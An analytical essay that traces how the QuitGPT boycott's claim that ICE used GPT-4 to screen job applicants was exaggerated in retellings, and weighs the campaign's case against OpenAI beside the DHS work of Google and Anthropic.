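QuitGPT's sentence about ICE's résumé screener was accurate when the campaign published it in February 2026, but most people probably heard a less precise version. Within about two weeks, reporters were writing "ChatGPT" instead of "GPT-4", and the actor Mark Ruffalo had told his followers that OpenAI's technology "powers ICE." From March, the campaign focused on OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, and ICE became a minor complaint.

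The wording affects how strong the case for the boycott looks. Someone who believes that ICE runs on ChatGPT has a much better reason to cancel than someone who knows that ICE used GPT-4 to score job applications, apparently for six months at most.

### The campaign's own sentence

The February wording comes from two unofficial copies of quitgpt.org, dated February 3 and February 17. Both include the sentence "ICE's resume screening tool is powered by OpenAI's GPT-4." Press quotations suggest that the copies are faithful. Townhall's *Democrats Boycotting OpenAI Over Support for Trump* quoted a paragraph from the campaign's site that matches the later copy word for word, including a phrase about users who "don't know about alternatives" that the campaign had shortened since February 3. Futurism quoted the line about ICE killing Americans, which is in both copies.

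QuitGPT put the sentence in its answer to the question "Aren't all the AI companies bad? Why ChatGPT?" It cited the screener, the donations and the lobbying money as reasons for singling out OpenAI. Further down, the page listed six grievances under their own headings, none of them about ICE.

Elsewhere on the page, the organizers said they hoped to "send a clear signal to ICE enablers" by making an example of ChatGPT. Calling OpenAI an enabler is a judgment about its responsibility, which goes beyond the factual claim that ICE used GPT-4. The organizers did not explain how much a company has to help ICE to count as an enabler.

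### How supporters and reporters reworded it

The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman was among the first to make ICE the main reason to quit. In a video on LinkedIn, he called canceling ChatGPT "one of the most impactful things you can do to fight ICE," according to Black Enterprise's *OpenAI President Exposed As Mega MAGA Donor*. A forum post about one of his videos, *A Message Regarding ICE in Minnesota and the USA*, said his reasons were that OpenAI was Trump's biggest funder and that ICE used ChatGPT. This summary may be looser than what Bregman said, but it shows what one sympathetic viewer took from him, and it doesn't mention the résumés.

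Most news coverage said the tool screened résumés but was imprecise about the model. On February 12, Geo News (2026) referred to tools "powered by ChatGPT-4," which combines the name of the app with the name of the model. Tom's Guide wrote of "ChatGPT-style models" at "agencies such as" ICE, although the inventory entry covered only ICE. Financial News began its article by referring to tools built on "ChatGPT technology" but ended by correctly describing a GPT-4-based résumé screening tool that DHS had disclosed. TechRadar correctly called the tool a résumé screening system that ran on an OpenAI model, and qualified ChatGPT's connection to ICE with the phrase "however tenuous."

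Ruffalo's post drew more than 40 million views and was probably the most widely read statement about OpenAI and ICE. Rude Vulture's *Mark Ruffalo Wants You To Boycott ChatGPT* quotes him as writing, "ChatGPT's president is Trump's biggest donor. Their tech powers ICE." The second sentence is defensible in that OpenAI's technology did power something at ICE. But most readers would take it to mean that the agency depends on OpenAI for its work, including arrests and deportations, and nothing in the public record shows that.

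(Financial News, a Korean outlet, quoted Ruffalo in English as calling Brockman "one of" Trump's biggest donors and saying that the technology was "empowering ICE." Those differences probably come from translating his post into Korean and back.)

Resist and Unsubscribe, the website of Scott Galloway's campaign against large technology companies, endorsed QuitGPT and called ChatGPT "a facilitator of ICE. Enough said." The endorsement did not mention the résumé screener or include details of any OpenAI sales to ICE. The site does give such details for companies it considers "active enablers of ICE": AT&T has $90 million in network and IT projects, Dell's contracting arm has $18 million, and FedEx has a $2.3 million delivery contract.

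Blakely Thornton, an influencer whom Black Enterprise quoted at length, made the most extreme version of the argument, accusing OpenAI of collaborating with the administration to terrorize immigrants, detain children and murder citizens. Nothing known about the résumé screener supports this. It scored applicants for jobs at ICE, and no public evidence connects it to an arrest or a shooting. By contrast, the British consumer group Ethical Consumer told its readers about CV screening, the use described in the inventory.

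By March a new sentence, "ICE uses OpenAI technology for recruitment," was circulating. It appears in a forum post titled *QuitGPT*, under the line "ChatGPT takes Trump's killer robot deal." The Daily Star's *OpenAI faces backlash over Pentagon deal; QuitGPT movement arises* quoted the killer robot line from the campaign's website, so that line is certainly the campaign's. The ICE sentence probably is too, because the text around it closely follows the February page, with small changes such as "cozying up to the White House" instead of "cozying up to Trump." But the person who posted it could have edited the text, so the attribution is uncertain.

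The March sentence avoids the confusion with ChatGPT, but "recruitment" is broader than résumé screening. It could include advertising jobs, interviewing applicants or checking their backgrounds, none of which appear in the inventory entry. The sentence is also harder to check, because a reader can find the entry by searching the DHS inventory for "GPT-4" and "resume", but "OpenAI technology" is much less specific.

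Townhall correctly identified the tool and credited FedScoop, but its next paragraph mentioned the screening error that had sent undertrained recruits into the field. No public source connects that error to an OpenAI model. Townhall did not claim a connection either, but someone reading quickly could easily infer one.

### The argument for quitting

The organizers never set out a step-by-step argument from the résumé screener to the boycott. Their statements, together with those of their allies, imply one like this:

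1. ICE used an OpenAI model to screen résumés.
2. The tool helped ICE expand.
3. OpenAI therefore shares responsibility for what ICE does.
4. People who subscribe to ChatGPT fund OpenAI.
5. If enough of them quit, OpenAI and other AI companies will behave differently.

The inventory supports the opening claim only for the period before the screener was retired. DHS had listed it as retired by July 2026, so a person who canceled that August because ICE "uses" it was objecting to a use that had ended. The organizers are not known to have responded to the retirement. They could reasonably argue that a company remains responsible for how its products were used the previous winter, but they would then need to write that ICE "used" the screener.

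### Did the screener help ICE expand?

ICE's technology chief, Dustin Goetz, gave the best evidence that AI helped with hiring. According to MeriTalk, he called the time his staff had saved on résumés "monumental," especially under an administration that wanted as many people in the field as possible. An agency that sorts applications faster can make job offers sooner, which is presumably why ICE adopted the later GPT-4 tool.

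The dates suggest that GPT-4 doesn't deserve much credit for ICE's expansion. ICE announced in January 2026 that it had hired 12,000 officers, and the inventory lists the screener as starting that same month. Unless the start date is wrong, or Goetz's staff had been using the same tool in the fall, ICE carried out most of its expansion without the screener. ICE also had billions of dollars in new funding and was offering $50,000 bonuses, which would attract applicants however their résumés were screened. If OpenAI's models had been unavailable, ICE could have used a competitor's model or hired more people to read résumés.

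Goetz made another remark that fits the campaign's fears better. He said ICE could not meet the administration's goals for arrests and deportations with the officers it had, "even when we hire them," and that technology would have to make up the difference. This suggests ICE wanted AI to help each officer make more arrests. A supplier of that kind of AI would directly help with enforcement. But Goetz was talking about tools for officers in general, not about GPT-4 or the screener.

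The organizers did not claim that the screener had added any particular number of officers, and their argument may not need one, since a tool can help with hiring without being decisive. The evidence supports the claim that ICE adopted the screener to make hiring easier, but it is unknown whether ICE deployed any additional officers as a result.

### Does OpenAI share responsibility?

OpenAI's defenders could point out that it sells a general-purpose model to many customers, and that scoring job applications is an ordinary office task. If supplying ICE with any ordinary service makes a company responsible for its raids, then FedEx is responsible for them too, because it delivers ICE's parcels. Resist and Unsubscribe accepts that conclusion and asks people to cancel their FedEx accounts. It also lists Comcast for providing cable television to five ICE "war rooms." QuitGPT wants people to do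 one easy thing, so it can't target every such supplier without losing its focus.

OpenAI may also not have known about the tool, but that is an excuse only for the period before January 28, 2026, when DHS published the inventory. After that, OpenAI could have found out who had supplied the model, asked for the tool's test results, or said publicly that it didn't want its models used this way. It is not known to have done any of these.

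Altman's private criticism makes this silence somewhat harder to defend, because a chief executive who thinks an agency is "going too far" has a reason to care how it uses his company's products. But he could, without contradicting himself, object to how ICE arrests people and see no harm in software that helps it choose better officers. Careless hiring was one of the complaints of ICE's critics.

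The campaign's argument relies on more than the screener. QuitGPT wrote that OpenAI's executives were "cozying up to Trump while ICE is killing Americans." It put the two side by side without claiming that one caused the other. The implied connection is political, since Brockman gave $25 million to a committee supporting Trump, whose administration runs ICE.

The argument about the Brockmans' donation is better than the one about software, at least in terms of money. Scoring 60,000 résumés with GPT-4 would have cost ICE about $4,700 at OpenAI's original prices, and the Brockmans donated more than 5,000 times that. But this argument is about Brockman's responsibility as a donor, not OpenAI's as a supplier.

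Some protesters also held OpenAI's staff responsible. Platformer reported that protesters outside the company's headquarters in March chanted "Quit your job!" and that someone had written the same words on the street in chalk. By then the anger was about surveillance and weapons. Employees are a more natural target than subscribers because they have a say in what OpenAI sells.

### Do subscribers fund it?

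ICE, or a contractor working for it, paid for access to the model used in the screener, so people who pay for ChatGPT fund OpenAI but did not fund the screener. TechRadar described the concern more carefully, as the idea that subscriptions "might indirectly support" a company whose tools are part of controversial government work. Some of the subscription money also helps pay for OpenAI's next model.

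OpenAI's finances weaken even this indirect link. QuitGPT said that OpenAI was "losing 3x more than they earn." Bregman, in the post that Black Enterprise quoted, said the company was spending three dollars for every dollar it brought in. These claims differ, since a company that spends $3 for each $1 of revenue loses $2. By either figure, investors were covering most of OpenAI's costs, so a subscriber's $20 a month paid for a fairly small part of what the company did.

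The organizers argue for the boycott on the grounds that a company that depends on investors has to keep showing them growth, so a fall in subscriptions could do damage out of proportion to the lost revenue. "We can push OpenAI over the edge," they wrote in February. That seems too optimistic for a company with hundreds of millions of weekly users, but the mechanism is plausible.

The forum user who posted about Bregman's video urged people to quit even if they didn't pay, because it would "send a message." The financial effect of free users leaving is harder to judge. A free user who sees no advertisements costs OpenAI money with each question, so the company may save a little when they leave. But it also loses potential advertising revenue and a potential subscriber, and both matter more as it adds advertisements to ChatGPT.

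### Would quitting change what companies do?

None of the campaign's published demands concerns ICE, so OpenAI could meet them all and continue supplying the agency. Someone who quit to "fight ICE" could therefore see the boycott succeed completely without any change at ICE. There is no record of the organizers responding to this problem. They may be relying on fear of a boycott to make executives more cautious about everything connected to Trump.

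The organizers have some evidence that the boycott influenced OpenAI. In *Raving Against the Machine*, they pointed out that Altman had admitted at a staff meeting to mishandling the Pentagon agreement, and that several prominent employees had resigned since the boycott began. Neither development involved ICE, and both came when OpenAI was also under pressure from its own staff and the press. The organizers themselves gave employees some of the credit.

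Frank van Harmelen, an AI researcher at VU Amsterdam, thought a campaign like this could work because OpenAI cares about its image, as Shell and the airline KLM do. He told VU Amsterdam (2026) that it would "definitely be very useful." His argument depends on people associating the company with something they dislike, not on how much revenue OpenAI loses. Ruffalo's four words about ICE were more effective for that purpose than the accurate sentence.

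Larger customers might give the boycott more force. The organizers described a supporter at the University of Edinburgh who had collected 500 signatures asking the university to cancel a contract worth more than $1 million a year, about what 4,200 individual subscribers pay. A university also has to give reasons for its decision, so it would probably look more closely at the claim about ICE than someone who sees it on Instagram.

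### The case for boycotting one company

The organizers deliberately chose a single target. They quote Bregman's view that the most effective consumer boycotts are "narrow, and they are easy." Switching chatbots takes a few minutes and costs nothing, while giving up every company that works with the government would be close to impossible. They also told Psst.org that if they can show they "can hurt ChatGPT," they can show every other major company that they can hold it accountable too.

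Bregman compared QuitGPT with the Montgomery bus boycott of 1955–56, which targeted one bus company in one city. That is a good precedent for choosing a narrow target. An important difference is that Black riders in Montgomery refused the service that segregated them, whereas people who quit ChatGPT are refusing a different product from the one ICE used and have no direct dealings with ICE's supplier over the screener. It also took a court ruling, not just the boycott, to desegregate Montgomery's buses.

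Many people first responded by asking about other companies. When a forum user shared the campaign's website in Beep, *A “QuitGPT” campaign is urging people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions*, one person replied "Google ?" Another added Microsoft, Tesla, Twitter, Nvidia and Nestlé, and suggested not buying anything at all.

The organizers partly agreed with them. Their February 3 page granted that there were "many reasons to hate big AI companies" and recommended open-source chatbots first, adding that "even Claude or Gemini" were better than ChatGPT. By February 17 they had dropped that comparison, listed the two as "alternate corporate options," and added that larger companies do much more to enable authoritarianism than smaller ones. Google is much larger than OpenAI, so this reasoning seems to count against recommending Gemini. Galloway's allied campaign asks people to cancel YouTube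 Premium and Google One.

### Google's and Anthropic's work for Homeland Security

Google's record with DHS is no better than OpenAI's. The January 2026 inventory, which named GPT-4 in the résumé entry, also listed Google's video generator, Veo 3, among the tools DHS used for public affairs material. In 2025, The Intercept reported that CBP planned to store video from surveillance towers on the Arizona border in Google's cloud, where other companies' software would identify people and vehicles. Border surveillance is much closer to immigration enforcement than scoring job applications is, although this project was for CBP rather than ICE and involved Google's cloud storage rather than Gemini.

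Anthropic has a stronger case, though it took part in DHS's 2024 pilots and the department let its employees use Claude until 2025. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in January 2026 that the company had no contracts with ICE.

The Decoder, citing Semafor, reported that Anthropic had also refused requests from contractors working with federal law enforcement, because its policy prohibits using Claude for "domestic surveillance." The restriction applies to ICE, the FBI and the Secret Service. OpenAI is not known to have refused comparable requests involving ICE. Anthropic's policy doesn't define domestic surveillance precisely, and two senior officials worried that the company could apply it selectively.

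This policy probably would not have stopped ICE from building its résumé screener on Claude, because reading applications that people have sent in voluntarily is not surveillance in any usual sense. So the use QuitGPT complained about could have happened with Claude too, particularly if ICE had bought access through a contractor.

Someone who objects to AI companies working for security agencies in general would have the same objection to Claude. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, wrote that Anthropic was the first leading AI developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. He described Claude as "extensively deployed" across the Pentagon and other national security agencies for work such as intelligence analysis. He published this on February 26, the day before Anthropic's break with the Pentagon, while explaining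 which uses he would not accept. Farrant reported that Trump then said he would direct federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. That made ICE less likely to use Claude, but because of Trump's decision rather than Anthropic's.

Nor does criticism of ICE separate the companies. Semafor's *Silicon Valley divided over response to Minneapolis shootings* (2026) noted that Altman and Amodei both condemned what was happening in Minneapolis and both combined this with praise for Trump. (Amodei did so in public and Altman in a message to his staff.)

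The ICE issue alone gives the campaign a reasonable case for preferring Claude to ChatGPT, but hardly any for preferring Gemini. The recommendation makes more sense as a response to the Brockmans' donations, which were the campaign's main complaint.

### The shift to the Pentagon

ICE became less prominent in the campaign almost immediately after OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon on February 27. QuitGPT put the "killer robot deal" at the top of its website. The statement that Farrant quoted accused Altman of accepting a "corrupt deal" that would allow killer robots and mass surveillance, but the quoted passages don't mention ICE. In local coverage, KALW's *Pentagon deal sparks protest outside of OpenAI HQ in San Francisco* (2026) and Local News Matters (2026) both attributed the March 3 protest to the agreement.

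The new grievance was easier to argue from. OpenAI had signed the agreement itself and Altman had announced it, so nobody had to work out whether a contractor was involved or whether the company knew. Anthropic had also just refused the Pentagon's terms, which gave people an obvious alternative. No competitor had publicly turned down the résumé screening work.

Some later accounts left ICE out of the campaign's origins. The New Arab wrote that the movement emerged as news came out about OpenAI's links to the Pentagon and about the Brockmans' donation. OpenAI had an earlier Pentagon contract, from June 2025, but it made the agreement that caused the outcry more than three weeks after the boycott began. In June 2026, when OpenAI had reportedly filed confidentially for a stock market listing, Tom's Guide summarized the campaign's complaint as the company having too much power, influence and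 political clout.

In the Psst.org interview, the organizers said their core goal was to get OpenAI to "stop enabling authoritarianism." They did not mention ICE or the résumé screener. The interviewers' introduction mentioned "immigration enforcement tools," but as something many AI companies were involved in.

### Where ICE reappeared

ICE also came up in the organizers' next project, Bleeding the Future, which asks politicians to refuse money from the super PAC Leading the Future. The coalition behind the campaign has more than 50 groups, including the immigrant rights organizations Make the Road and Mijente. The campaign's summary of what the super PAC wants covers surveillance, jobs and legal immunity, but not ICE. A supporter, Aru Shiney-Ajay of the climate group Sunrise Movement, brings up ICE on the campaign's website, where she says that politicians can't claim to oppose the agency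 while benefiting from "the AI companies that supply its surveillance tech."

This claim is new and much more serious than the sentence about résumés. It fairly describes Palantir, whose co-founder Joe Lonsdale backs the super PAC and whose software helps ICE find people. There is no public evidence that it is true of OpenAI. Because the website repeatedly names "ChatGPT & Palantir" together, a reader could easily apply the claim to both.

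In late September 2026, protesters gathered outside DevDay, OpenAI's annual conference for software developers, at Fort Mason in San Francisco. Zazoom's *Intelligenza artificiale* (2026), carrying a report from the Italian news agency LaPresse, said that dozens of protesters wanted OpenAI to end its relations with the Trump administration. More than 15 organizations took part, including Bay Resistance, the Tech Workers Coalition and the service workers' union SEIU, according to *2026 OpenAI 开发者日遭多个组织抗议* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Verge's coverage. Some protesters wore cardboard robot costumes and swung prop scythes. The protesters focused mainly on the environmental effects of data centers and the concentration of power in the AI industry.

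A demand to end relations with the administration would include any work for ICE. But by the time of the protest, DHS had listed the résumé screener as retired for about two months or more, so anyone there who said that ICE "uses" it was out of date. There is also no publicly known contract between OpenAI and ICE that protesters could have demanded OpenAI cancel.
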